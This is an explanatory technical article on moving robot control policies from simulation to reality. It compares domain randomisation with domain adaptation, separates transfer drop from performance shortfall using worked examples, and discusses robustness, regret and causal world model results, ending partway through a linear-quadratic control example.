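# Robust or optimal? Domain randomisation and domain adaptation for moving policies from simulation to reality

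## Training in simulation and acting in reality

Sim-to-real transfer means training a controller in a computer simulation and then running it on a physical machine, usually a robot. The controller, called a policy, is a rule that maps the robot's observations to its actions. In most current work it is a neural network. No simulation copies the physical world exactly, so a policy that works in the simulator may work badly or fail on the robot. Engineers have two main ways of dealing with this mismatch. Domain randomisation trains the policy on many varied versions of the simulator so that the policy tolerates the mismatch. Domain adaptation uses data from the real system to reduce it.

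*Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) reports that walking policies for legged robots routinely transfer from simulation to hardware with no further training. Policies for manipulation, where a robot handles objects, typically still need some real-world data.

### Why robots learn in simulation

Collecting experience on real robots is slow and can be dangerous. Recording roughly 130,000 demonstrations for RT-1, a model for controlling robots, took 17 months and 13 robots (He and Xu, 2026, *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*). Learning by trial and error often takes hundreds of thousands or millions of samples, which could mean thousands of hours of robot time (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017, *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*). It also involves trying random actions, which can be dangerous on hardware. Tan, Zhang and colleagues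 (2018, *Sim-to-Real*), who trained a four-legged robot called the Minitaur to trot and gallop, note that every fall can damage the machine.

A fall in simulation does no damage, and many attempts can run at once. By simulating thousands of robots in parallel, Rudin and colleagues trained a walking policy for another four-legged robot, ANYmal, in under four minutes for flat ground and about twenty minutes for rough ground. He and Xu report that the policies then worked on the real robot.

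### How reinforcement learning finds a policy

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error so as to raise a numerical score. The standard mathematical description of the setting is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, write it as $M = (S, A, P, R, H, s_1)$, with these parts:

- $S$, the states: every situation that the robot and its surroundings can be in, such as joint angles, speeds and the position of an object.
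- $A$, the actions that the robot can take.
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the transition rule: the probability that state $s'$ comes next if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$.
- $R(s, a)$, the reward: a number that scores each step.
- $H$, the horizon: the number of steps in one run, or episode.
- $s_1$, the state in which every episode starts.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the robot got there. The return is the total reward over an episode, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. (Many papers also multiply later rewards by a discount factor, so that they count for less.)

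For the Minitaur, the reward at each step was the distance the robot had moved in the desired direction, minus a small penalty for energy use. An episode lasted 1,000 steps, or ended early if the body tilted by more than 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. After each batch of episodes, the learning algorithm changed the network's weights to make the more rewarding actions more likely. The robot could not observe its full state, since it had no sensors for the forces on its feet. This more realistic case is called a partially observable MDP. The policy worked from twelve numbers: roll, pitch, the angular velocities along those two axes, and eight motor angles.

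A simulator also has adjustable parameters, such as masses, friction coefficients and delays. Collect them in a list $\xi$. Each setting of $\xi$ gives its own transition rule and therefore its own MDP, so a simulator is really a whole family of MDPs. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ under one setting is

$$J(\pi, \xi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where the average runs over whatever is random in the policy and in the transitions.

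### The reality gap

The reality gap is the mismatch between the simulator and the real system. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's return in simulation and its return in reality. The reality gap is a property of the two environments, so policies can differ in how much return they lose to it.

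Optimisation can produce a large gap between performance in simulation and in reality. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, measured this gap on a four-legged robot whose gait depended on two numbers. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which varies the best candidates over many generations, to find the gait that covered the most ground in ten simulated seconds. Over ten runs, the winning gaits covered an average of 1,294 mm in the simulator and 411 mm on the robot, with a very wide spread in the real results. Because the gait had only two numbers to vary, the team could map the whole space, using 5,500 trials on the real robot and 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have a single important peak, and the good regions of the two maps overlapped in only one small zone. An optimiser selects gaits by their simulated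 score, so it also keeps those that score well only because the simulator models slipping feet inaccurately.

The simplest source of mismatch is a wrong parameter value. For example, a simulator may include friction in its equations but use the wrong value for it. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues note in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* that simulators often underestimate friction, and that the resulting motor commands can be too weak to get the real robot moving.

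Other errors come from effects that the simulator lacks. Tan and colleagues first assumed that motor torque rises in proportion to current. In a real motor the torque levels off, and the Minitaur often sank down or could not lift its feet, although the same controller worked in simulation. Their physics engine also applied commands and returned sensor readings instantly, whereas the real control loop had a delay of 15 to 19 milliseconds. A policy that is stable with instant feedback may oscillate when there is a delay. Simulators are also weak at modelling contact, as the slipping feet show, and most treat a robot's links as perfectly rigid, although real links bend and vibrate under load.

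Simulated images can also be wrong, because simple renderers assume an idealised pinhole camera and leave out lens flare and the distortions of a rolling shutter, which records a picture line by line. Features that a network learns from such images may not work with a real camera; the object detector that Tobin and colleagues trained was off by 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images and by about 1.5 cm on real ones.

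Adjusting $\xi$ can make the simulator match the robot if only parameter values are wrong, but not if the simulator omits a physical effect. *Physical AI* gives the example of a simulator with no model of cable twisting, an omission that no choice of parameters can correct. The theory of Chen and colleagues assumes the favourable case, in which the real system is one of the MDPs in the simulator's family.

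### One pass of domain randomisation

Training on the nominal simulator means setting every parameter to its single best estimate. Domain randomisation replaces that estimate with a probability distribution $p(\xi)$ and trains across it. The basic procedure is short:

1. Build a simulator, calibrate it roughly against the robot, and choose which parameters to vary and over what ranges.
2. At the start of an episode, draw a value for each of these parameters.
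3. Run the current policy for the whole episode with those values fixed. The policy does not receive the values as input.
4. After a batch of episodes, update the policy to raise its average return.
5. Repeat from step 2 until training is done, then run the policy on the robot with no further training (zero-shot transfer).

In symbols, the procedure looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[J(\pi, \xi)\right].$$

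The key change from ordinary reinforcement learning is the outer average over $\xi$, which means one policy has to serve every draw. Tobin and colleagues, writing about images, hoped that with enough variety the real world might look to the model like one more variation. However, Peng, Pinto and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Generalizing from simulation* that randomising the dynamics made training about three times slower.

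Drawing the parameters once per episode is the most common choice. Muratore and colleagues say that it has no rigorous theoretical justification, but they give a practical reason for it. If the cubes in a simulated stack changed size at every time step, they would overlap or lose contact, and the stack would move in ways that no physical stack does. Resizing them once, before the episode starts, avoids this.

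### Three forms of domain adaptation

Basic randomisation trains without any real data, apart from whatever went into the calibration. Domain adaptation depends on real data, and can use it to change any of three things:

- The simulator: engineers record how the robot moves and then re-estimate the parameters, or add a learned correction, until simulated motion matches the recording.
- The inputs: a separate network translates images, or the features that the policy extracts from them, so that simulated and real pictures become more alike.
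- The policy: training continues on data from the real robot.

Usage varies between papers. Aljalbout and colleagues use "domain adaptation" mainly for methods that adapt the inputs, and classify system identification (estimating simulator parameters from measurements) separately. One borderline case is a policy with memory, whose actions depend on past observations as well as the current one. It can adjust to the robot it is running on even though its weights stay fixed.

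In practice people mix the approaches. Tan and colleagues took a Minitaur apart, weighed and measured the pieces, built a better motor model and added the missing delay to the simulator. They also randomised the simulator's physics. He and Xu read this work as showing that randomisation has limits, because it was not enough for the Minitaur without the better motor model.

### Where the methods came from

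The idea of training on a deliberately varied simulator is older than deep learning. It comes from evolutionary robotics, which breeds robot controllers by selection and mutation. In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned that programs that work well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested whether noise could help. They evolved small neural networks for the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across, in simulators with no noise, with the level of noise they had measured on the real robot, and with double that level. They scored each controller out of ten on the quality of its behaviour in simulation, and out of ten on how closely the real robot's behaviour matched. The averages over five runs were as follows.

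| Noise in the simulator | Obstacle avoidance: quality | Obstacle avoidance: match | Light seeking: quality | Light seeking: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Five runs per condition, scored by eye, are only suggestive. The individual failures are more convincing because their causes are visible. One controller from the noiseless simulator circled the arena by turning exactly ninety degrees each time. The real robot could never repeat that turn precisely, and it ended up hitting things. One controller from the double-noise simulator needed random jolts in its sensor readings to drive forwards. On the real robot, which was less noisy, it jittered from side to side and barely advanced.

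Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, concluded that the variation should change from trial to trial, since a controller can come to depend on noise that is always there. He wanted simulators that were easy to build, and also quick to run because evolving collision avoidance on a real Khepera had taken an earlier team 65 hours. His simulator for a robot in a T-shaped maze had about 300 lines of code. It treated the walls as an endless corridor and randomised the sensor readings at the junction, where that description is inaccurate. Controllers that scored reliably across all this variation also worked on the real robot. But he warned that no reliable controller would evolve if there was too much variation.

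Deep learning researchers revived the idea between 2016 and 2018. Sadeghi and Levine flew a real quadrotor with a policy trained only on rendered scenes, and Tobin and colleagues randomised textures, lights and camera positions to train their object detector. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) extended the method from images to physics, varying mass, friction, damping and delay so that a robot could push objects on a real table without further training.

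Jakobi counted a transfer as successful if the robot reliably did its task in reality. This standard is reasonable, but a controller can meet it and still be slow or wasteful. Jakobi and colleagues had already marked quality and match separately in 1995, and thought it was probably a coincidence that both peaked at the same noise level. Mouret and colleagues later found gaits that performed about equally well in simulation and on the robot, yet fell short of the best real gait, which covered about 1,500 mm. A policy can therefore lose little performance when moved from simulation to reality (a small transfer drop) and still be well below the best return achievable in reality (a large shortfall).

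## Why a tolerant policy need not be the best one

Comparing a policy's return in simulation with its return on the robot gives the transfer drop, but it does not reveal the shortfall.

### Transfer drop and shortfall

Write $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in simulation, averaged over the training distribution $p(\xi)$, and $J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ for its expected return on the real system. Then

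$$\text{Drop}(\pi) = J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi),$$

$$\text{Shortfall}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_{\text{real}}(\pi') - J_{\text{real}}(\pi).$$

The drop compares one policy in two environments. The shortfall compares two policies in one environment, so the simulator does not appear in it. Subtracting one line from the other gives

$$\text{Shortfall}(\pi) = \text{Drop}(\pi) + \left[\max_{\pi'} J_{\text{real}}(\pi') - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\right].$$

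If the drop is zero, the shortfall equals the term in brackets, which is the gap between the policy's simulated score and the best return achievable in reality. That gap can be large. For example, a walking robot that never moves covers no ground in any simulator or in reality, so its drop is zero but its shortfall is the full return of a good gait.

The names vary between papers. Chen and colleagues define the shortfall as $\text{Gap}(\pi)$ and call it the "sim-to-real gap", a phrase that other researchers use for the drop, or for the mismatch between simulator and reality. Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, use "sim-to-real optimality" for the case in which the best policy in the simulator is also the best one in reality. They observe that most sim-to-real methods aim at robustness and optimise proxies, such as the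 simulator's accuracy or variety, instead of real performance. Part of the reason is probably that measuring the shortfall requires knowing the best real return, whereas anyone with a simulator and a robot can measure the drop. Mouret and colleagues knew the best real return only because their gait had just two parameters and they had run thousands of trials on the robot.

### A robot on a floor of unknown grip

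A small example shows how the two quantities can differ. A robot must choose one fixed speed $v$ on a floor whose grip $g$ it cannot observe. Its reward each second is $v$ if $v \le g$, but if $v > g$ it slips and the reward is $-1$. The real floor has $g = 1.0$, so the best speed is 1.0, which gives a reward of 1 per second.

Suppose that training draws $g$ uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5. At any speed up to 0.5 the robot never slips, and its average return is simply $v$. At speeds between 0.5 and 1.5 the floor holds with probability $1.5 - v$ and the robot slips with probability $v - 0.5$, so the average is

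$$v(1.5 - v) - (v - 0.5) = 0.5 + 0.5v - v^2.$$

The slope of this curve is $0.5 - 2v$, which is negative at every speed above 0.25. Going faster than 0.5 therefore only lowers the average, and the best fixed speed is 0.5. This speed earns 0.5 on every floor in the range, so there is no drop on any of them, but on the real floor that is only half the optimum.

With a narrower range of 0.9 to 1.1, the floor holds with probability $(1.1 - v)/0.2$, and the average return within the range becomes $5(0.9 + 0.1v - v^2)$. Its slope, $5(0.1 - 2v)$, is again negative throughout, so the best speed is the lower edge, 0.9. The shortfall on the real floor shrinks to 0.1. But if the true grip is 0.8, this policy slips and earns $-1$, while the slower one would still earn 0.5.

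Finally, if the range stays wide but the penalty is removed, so that a slip earns 0, the average reward is $v(1.5 - v)$ for speeds above 0.5. It peaks at $v = 0.75$, where its slope $1.5 - 2v$ is zero. At that speed the robot slips whenever $g < 0.75$, which happens on a quarter of the training floors. The policy fails on these floors even though it was trained on them, because the reward gained from going faster on the other floors outweighs the reward lost to slips.

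| Training range for $g$ | Slip earns | Best fixed speed | Average return in simulation | Return on the real floor | Drop | Shortfall | Return if $g$ were 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 exactly | −1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | −1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | −1 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.75 | −0.19 | 0.25 | 0 |

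The top three policies all have a drop of zero, yet their real returns are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. The bottom policy has a negative drop because it does better on the real floor than it does on average in simulation. Testing it on that floor alone would not show that it slips on a quarter of the others.

The speed of 0.5 is the best choice on average for an engineer who knows only that $g$ lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and who can choose only a fixed speed. The shortfall compares it with a choice made in hindsight, when $g$ is known. Whether the robot needs this caution depends on why the range is wide. It does if it will work on many different floors. But if it will work on one floor that nobody has measured, the policy is conservative, because it gives up return to stay safe in conditions that never occur. Measuring the floor could have made that caution unnecessary.

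### Where the shortfall comes from

Let $\pi_{\text{DR}}$ be the policy that truly maximises the average return over the training distribution, and $\hat\pi$ the policy that training actually delivers. The shortfall splits into two parts:

$$\text{Shortfall}(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{\max_{\pi'} J_{\text{real}}(\pi') - J_{\text{real}}(\pi_{\text{DR}})}_{\text{from the objective}} + \underbrace{J_{\text{real}}(\pi_{\text{DR}}) - J_{\text{real}}(\hat\pi)}_{\text{from imperfect training}}.$$

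More computing time can reduce the part of the shortfall caused by imperfect training, but the floor robot would stay at 0.5 however much it had. Chen and colleagues study only the part caused by the objective. They assume an "oracle" that always returns a policy that exactly maximises that objective.

The objective contributes to the shortfall partly because different environments call for different actions, and a single policy has to compromise between them. Sometimes the compromise is optimal in none of them. Suppose a robot has to turn a valve, and half the simulated valves open clockwise and half anticlockwise. Turning the right way earns 1, turning the wrong way earns $-1$, and leaving the valve alone earns 0.1. Turning in either direction averages zero, so the best fixed action is to leave the valve alone. That policy has a drop of zero and a shortfall of 0.9 on every valve. (A policy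 with memory could try one direction, feel the resistance and reverse.) In the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) says that a policy optimised across widely different dynamics may similarly favour actions that are safe across the whole range, and so behave conservatively even on the nominal robot.

Conflicting optima need not reduce performance much by themselves. If the floor robot's reward is changed to $1 - (v - g)^2$, driving too fast lowers the reward as much as driving too slowly by the same amount. The average reward is then highest when $v$ equals the mean of $g$, so for any range centred on 1.0 the policy picks $v = 1.0$, and the shortfall on the real floor is zero. Under the original reward, driving 0.1 too slowly on the real floor loses 0.1, while driving 0.1 too fast loses 2, so the speed with the highest average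 reward shifts towards driving too slowly. With a slip penalty of $c$ and the wide range, that speed is $(1.5 - c)/2$ until it reaches 0.5 at $c = 0.5$. With a mild penalty of 0.2, the robot drives at 0.65 and slips on 15% of floors.

With the full penalty of 1 and a range from $1 - w$ to $1 + w$, the best speed is $1 - w$ and the shortfall in return is exactly $w$, as long as $w$ is at most two-thirds. For wider ranges, the best policy no longer tolerates every floor, even with the full penalty. For grips between 0.2 and 1.8, the best average speed is 0.4, which slips on one floor in eight, because a speed of 0.2 would earn too little on all the others. Falls are usually expensive for real robots, so wide ranges will tend to make their policies more cautious, but the floor example shows that this depends on the penalty and the width of the range.

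A separate problem is that randomising the dynamics slows training, so a team with a fixed budget may stop well before reaching $\pi_{\text{DR}}$. Lee warns that excessive variation can make the problem unnecessarily difficult, and that implausible or inconsistent combinations of parameters can teach the policy the wrong invariances. These problems don't arise in the floor example, where the best speed follows from a line of algebra. With a neural network, the two parts of the shortfall are hard to tell apart from a single disappointing result. One way to separate them is to keep training. If the average return is still rising, the policy has not yet reached the optimum of its own objective.

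The remaining cause is that the real system lies outside the training range. If the narrow-range floor policy runs on a floor with a grip of 0.8, the drop is 1.9 and the shortfall is 1.8, which is easy to notice. An error in the other direction is much harder to notice. If the training grips lie between 0.3 and 0.7, the best speed is 0.3. The policy then earns 0.3 on the real floor, as it did in simulation, so there is no drop, but the shortfall is 0.7. A wrong simulator does not always do harm. Grips between 1.0 and 2.0 are too high on average, but training on them still gives a best speed of 1.0, the true optimum.

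Widening the ranges helps only if the simulator has a parameter for whatever is wrong. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, make this precise. They take the equation of motion that a simulator solves, and split each term (inertia, gravity, contact, the motors and so on) into its nominal value and the deviation that randomisation adds. Moving all the deviations to one side shows that randomising parameters is equivalent to adding an extra torque $\tau_{\text{DR}}(s; \xi)$ at the joints, which depends on the state $s$ and on the parameter draw. Let $\mathcal{F}_{\text{DR}}$ be the set of all such torque functions that the simulator can produce. Transfer by randomisation then requires

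$$\tau_{\text{reality gap}} \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{DR}}.$$

Randomising a simulator's parameters can miss some real effects if its motor model is too simple, such as lag in a robot's gear drives or cogging torque, which varies with a motor's position. The motor effects missing from the Minitaur simulation were a gap of this kind. Randomisation can also miss variation in contact softness, since simulators often do not allow it to be changed during training. To cover such effects, Cha and colleagues drew a small neural network with random weights at the start of each episode and added its output to the joint torques. They transferred the resulting walking policies to TOCABI, a humanoid 180 cm tall and weighing 100 kg.

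### An optimal controller with almost no tolerance

A policy can also be optimal and not tolerant at all. A speed of 1.0 is best on the real floor, but the robot slips if the grip is 0.999. Optimal policies can lack tolerance even when the reward has no sudden drop like the one in this example. In 1978, John Doyle published a counterexample that showed this for a standard class of optimal controllers.

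In linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, the system responds linearly to commands, Gaussian noise disturbs both the motion and the measurements, and the controller minimises an average penalty on squared errors and squared effort. The exact optimum has been known for decades. A Kalman filter estimates the hidden state from the noisy measurements, and the controller multiplies the estimate by a fixed gain. Engineers describe the loop's tolerance by its stability margins, which measure how far the real system can differ from the model before small errors grow instead of dying out. If the controller can observe the whole state, the optimum has guaranteed margins of 60 degrees of phase and 6 decibels of gain, which is a factor of two. Doyle found that no margins are guaranteed when the controller has to estimate the state.

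His system has two state variables, one input and one measurement. Let $q$ be the weight on state errors in the cost and $\sigma$ the intensity of the noise that disturbs the motion. The optimal controller and filter then have gains proportional to

$$f = 2 + \sqrt{4 + q}, \qquad d = 2 + \sqrt{4 + \sigma}.$$

Suppose that the real motor is $m$ times as strong as the model assumes. The loop can be stable only if every coefficient of its characteristic polynomial is positive, and two of the coefficients depend on $m$:

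$$1 + (1 - m)df > 0, \qquad d + f - 4 + 2(m - 1)df > 0.$$

So $m$ must lie between $1 - (d + f - 4)/(2df)$ and $1 + 1/(df)$. With $q = \sigma = 60$, both $f$ and $d$ equal 10 and the limits are 0.92 and 1.01, so a motor just over 1% stronger than modelled makes the loop unstable. Both limits approach 1 as $q$ and $\sigma$ grow, so for any margin an engineer asks for, some optimal LQG controller fails to provide it.

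Reinforcement learning has the same problem. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a discrete-time version of Doyle's system, for which the optimal controller is stable only if the gain stays between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times its modelled value. They searched for a controller by gradient ascent on the reward alone, taking 100 steps from each of 30,000 random starting points. The best one performed only 8.3% worse than the optimum. It was stable for gains between 0.9633 and 1.0109, so a motor 1.1% stronger than modelled would still make the system unstable. They then added random perturbations at the system's input during training, much as domain randomisation does. This improved the margins, with a loss of performance that depends on the size of the perturbations.

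Doyle's example shows that optimal controllers are not guaranteed to be robust, but it doesn't show that most are this fragile. The fragility appears when the controller has to estimate the state, as a robot's controller usually must. Venkataraman and Seiler also note that it can appear in systems that, unlike Doyle's, are stable to begin with.

### When robustness does bring near-optimality

Decision theorists call the distance from the best achievable result regret. For a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\xi$,

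$$\text{Regret}(\pi, \xi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \xi) - J(\pi, \xi),$$

and the shortfall is the regret in the real system. The maximum does not depend on $\pi$, so the policy with the highest average return over $p(\xi)$ is also the one with the lowest average regret. In that sense domain randomisation already aims at the right target. The difficulty is that the lowest average regret may still be high. On the wide range of floors, a robot that knew the grip each time would earn 1.0 on average. The best fixed speed earns 0.5, which leaves an average regret of 0.5.

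The lowest average regret is zero when one policy is optimal in every environment. If the floor robot's motor cannot go faster than 0.4, for example, full speed is the best choice on every floor between 0.5 and 1.5. Randomised training finds it, and both the drop and the shortfall disappear. In general, if some policy is optimal everywhere, the average-maximising policy must also have zero average regret. Since regret is never negative, it must then be zero in every environment, except perhaps a set with probability zero. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, treat this as the trivial case, in which an optimal policy is automatically robust.

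Real tasks may come close to this without reaching it. If some policy has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every environment, then the average-maximising policy has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$. By Markov's inequality, its regret can exceed $10\varepsilon$ on no more than a tenth of the draws. The real system might be in that tenth, so the policy's regret there is probably within this bound but not guaranteed to be.

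The other route to near-optimality is a stricter definition of robustness, under which a policy is robust if its regret is at most $\delta$ in every environment of some set. If the real system belongs to the set, the shortfall is at most $\delta$ by definition. This standard is much harder to meet than a small drop. A speed of 0.5 has a regret of 1.0 on a floor with grip 1.5, slower speeds do worse there, and any faster speed has a regret of more than 1.5 on some floor just too slippery for it. No fixed speed can therefore keep its regret below 1.0 across the wide range. Training for the worst case, which maximises the lowest return in the range, does not help because it also picks 0.5. A robot would have to change its speed with the floor to have low regret everywhere.

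### What low regret everywhere requires

If a robot always drives at the best speed for its floor, an observer can infer the floor's grip from the robot's speed. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) formalises this idea by proving that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

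They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network. This is a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects, with a probability for each variable's values given the values of its direct causes (its parents). The agent makes one decision $D$, based on whatever variables it can observe, and receives a utility $U$. A change to the environment, or shift, applies a fixed rule to a variable's value without looking at any other variable, for example by forcing the value to a constant or adding 2 to it. Random mixtures of such changes also count. The agent learns which shift $\sigma$ has occurred and responds with a policy $\pi_\sigma$, whose regret must not exceed $\delta$:

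$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta \quad \text{for every shift } \sigma.$$

If $\delta = 0$, the policies determine the whole causal graph of the variables that influence the utility, and all their probabilities. For a small positive $\delta$, an observer can still recover an approximate model, but the error in each probability grows in proportion to $\delta$, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, anyone with an approximately correct causal model can use it to work out low-regret policies.

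The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. The numbers below come from an example by Ceriscioli and Mohan, with floors standing in for its unnamed variables. Grip is either low or high. The probability of low grip is 0.7 on a wet floor and 0.1 on a dry one, but the observer does not know these values. The robot chooses to go slow or fast, and earns 1 for going slow when grip is low or fast when grip is high. The observer can then proceed as follows.

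1. Make the floor wet and see what the robot does. It chooses slow.
2. Mix two shifts: with probability $q$ the floor is wet, and otherwise the observer forces the grip to be high. If $p$ is the unknown probability of low grip on a wet floor, slow now earns $qp$ on average and fast earns $1 - qp$.
3. Vary $q$ until the robot switches from slow to fast. This happens where $qp = 1/2$. The switch comes at $q = 5/7$, so $p = 0.7$.
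4. Do the same with a dry floor, where the robot chooses fast, and mix in a forced low grip. The switch comes at $q = 5/9$, so the probability of high grip is 0.9.

The observer intervened to make the floor wet or dry, and the probability of low grip changed from 0.7 to 0.1. Wetness must therefore be a cause of grip. Repeating the procedure for the causes of wetness, and then for their causes, recovers the rest of the graph.

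Several assumptions limit what this means for robots. The best policy has to differ between at least some environments. This excludes the robot with a top speed of 0.4, which can do perfectly well without knowing anything about grip. The theorem also holds only for "almost all" environments, because a variable might happen to affect the spread of the utility but never its average, and then no decision would depend on it. The set of shifts includes every mixture of these changes to every environment variable, whereas randomised training normally covers chosen parameters over chosen ranges. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would still reveal some causal knowledge, though less.

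One objection is that no real robot receives a description of how its world has changed. Richens and Everitt reply that adapting without being told is harder. An agent that can do so could also adapt when given the description, by ignoring it, so the theorem applies to that agent too. Another objection is to the word "learned". The theorem shows that the agent's policies contain the same information as a causal model and that an observer could extract it, but not that the neural network has a separate part that works as a model, or that it uses one to choose actions.

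The most serious restriction for robotics is that the decision must not affect the other variables that determine its utility. The floor example meets this condition, because choosing a speed does not change the floor's grip. But a robot that pushes a box changes the box's position, and its reward depends on that position. The theorem therefore excludes ordinary Markov decision processes. Richens and Everitt thought that the assumption mainly simplified the proofs, and expected that the theorem could be extended. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), Ceriscioli and Mohan proved a version for agents whose actions change their environment, with a robot in an industrial plant as an example. Such a proof may need other assumptions instead. The algorithm in their earlier workshop paper takes as given the causal links immediately around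 the decision and the probabilities of the variables that the decision directly affects. In *General agents need world models* (2025), Richens, Everitt and Abel took a different approach and proved that any agent able to generalise across goals with many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

All of these results ask for competence across the board, whereas randomised training controls only an average. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, weakens the requirement to low average regret, and also allows policies that choose actions at random. The agent faces a series of bets. In each one it commits in advance to whether a given action, tried $n$ times in a given state, will lead to a given next state at most $k$ times or more often than that, and then has to carry out the $n$ attempts. An agent that often bets wrongly when the odds are clear must have high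 regret, so low regret limits how wrong its implied predictions can be. If the average regret, as a fraction of the best achievable success rate, is at most $\bar\delta$, the transition probabilities recovered from the bets have an average error of at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\frac{1 + 2\gamma}{1 - 2\gamma}} + \bar\delta\,\frac{1 + 2\gamma}{4\gamma} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

for any $\gamma$ between 0 and ½. With $\gamma = 0.25$, a thousand attempts per bet and an average regret of 2%, the two main terms add up to about 0.085. With a single attempt the bound says almost nothing, which fits the intuition that an agent can handle one-step tasks without an accurate model. When the agent cannot observe the full state, Nayebi's results concern its memory instead, which has to keep apart histories that lead to clearly different predictions.

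Nayebi's theorem averages over these bets, while domain randomisation averages over simulator parameters for a single task, so even a very good score in randomised training does not meet the theorem's condition. The floor robot with a top speed of 0.4 has zero regret on every floor it trained on, but an observer watching it would learn nothing about how those floors differ.

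## Choosing between the average case and the worst case

Domain randomisation maximises a policy's average return across simulators, but an engineer can use the same simulators to train for other objectives. The choice of objective determines how much return the policy gives up in likely conditions to perform better in unlikely ones.

### Five training objectives

Let $\hat\xi$ be the nominal parameter values and $\Xi$ a set of values the policy should handle. As before, $p(\xi)$ is the training distribution and $J(\pi, \xi)$ is the expected return.

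| Objective | What training looks for |
|---|---|
| Nominal | $\max_\pi J(\pi, \hat\xi)$ |
| Average | $\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}[J(\pi, \xi)]$ |
| Worst case | $\max_\pi \min_{\xi \in \Xi} J(\pi, \xi)$ |
| Worst-case regret | $\min_\pi \max_{\xi \in \Xi} \left[\max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \xi) - J(\pi, \xi)\right]$ |
| Conditional value at risk | $\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[J(\pi, \xi) \mid J(\pi, \xi) \le q_\alpha(\pi)\right]$ |

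Training on the nominal simulator alone takes the least effort and leaves no performance shortfall if the estimate is exact, but it offers no protection if the estimate is wrong. Control theorists call this approach certainty equivalence because the design treats the estimate as certain.

Optimising average performance weights each system by its probability, so it can select a policy that fails on some systems, as happened with the floor robot when slipping carried no penalty.

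The worst-case objective requires a set of possible systems but no probabilities over them. It guarantees a minimum return on every system in the set. However, one improbable system can determine the whole policy, and if every policy does equally badly on that system, the objective does not distinguish good policies from poor ones.

Worst-case regret avoids this problem, because a system on which no policy can do well produces little regret. It also bounds the shortfall for any real system in $\Xi$. But computing it requires the best achievable return for every $\xi$, and finding each of these is a separate optimisation problem.

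Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean return over the worst few per cent of draws. In the formula, $q_\alpha(\pi)$ is the return that the policy falls below on a fraction $\alpha$ of draws. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the average, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero the objective approaches the worst case. A small $\alpha$ requires more simulation because most runs contribute nothing to the estimate.

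### An unstable system with one unknown number

A system with a single state is enough to compare all five. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, use one as an example. It is a case of the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which differs from the LQG control in Doyle's counterexample in that the controller observes the full state. The state $x$ evolves as

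$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t + w_t,$$

where $u$ is the command and $w$ is random noise with variance 1. The true values are $a = 1.05$ and $b = 1$, so without control the state grows by 5% per step. The controller is one number $k$, called the gain, and the command is $u_t = k x_t$. Each step costs $x^2 + 1000u^2$, which makes control effort expensive.

If $a + k$ lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the state settles at $1/(1 - (a+k)^2)$, and the long-run average cost per step is

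$$C(k, a) = \frac{1 + 1000k^2}{1 - (a + k)^2}.$$

Otherwise the state grows without limit and the cost is infinite. For a known $a$, the best gain is $k = -aP/(P + 1000)$, where $P$ is the positive solution of $P^2 - (1000a^2 - 999)P - 1000 = 0$. The minimum cost is $P$. For $a = 1.05$, this gives $k = -0.106$ and a cost of about 112.

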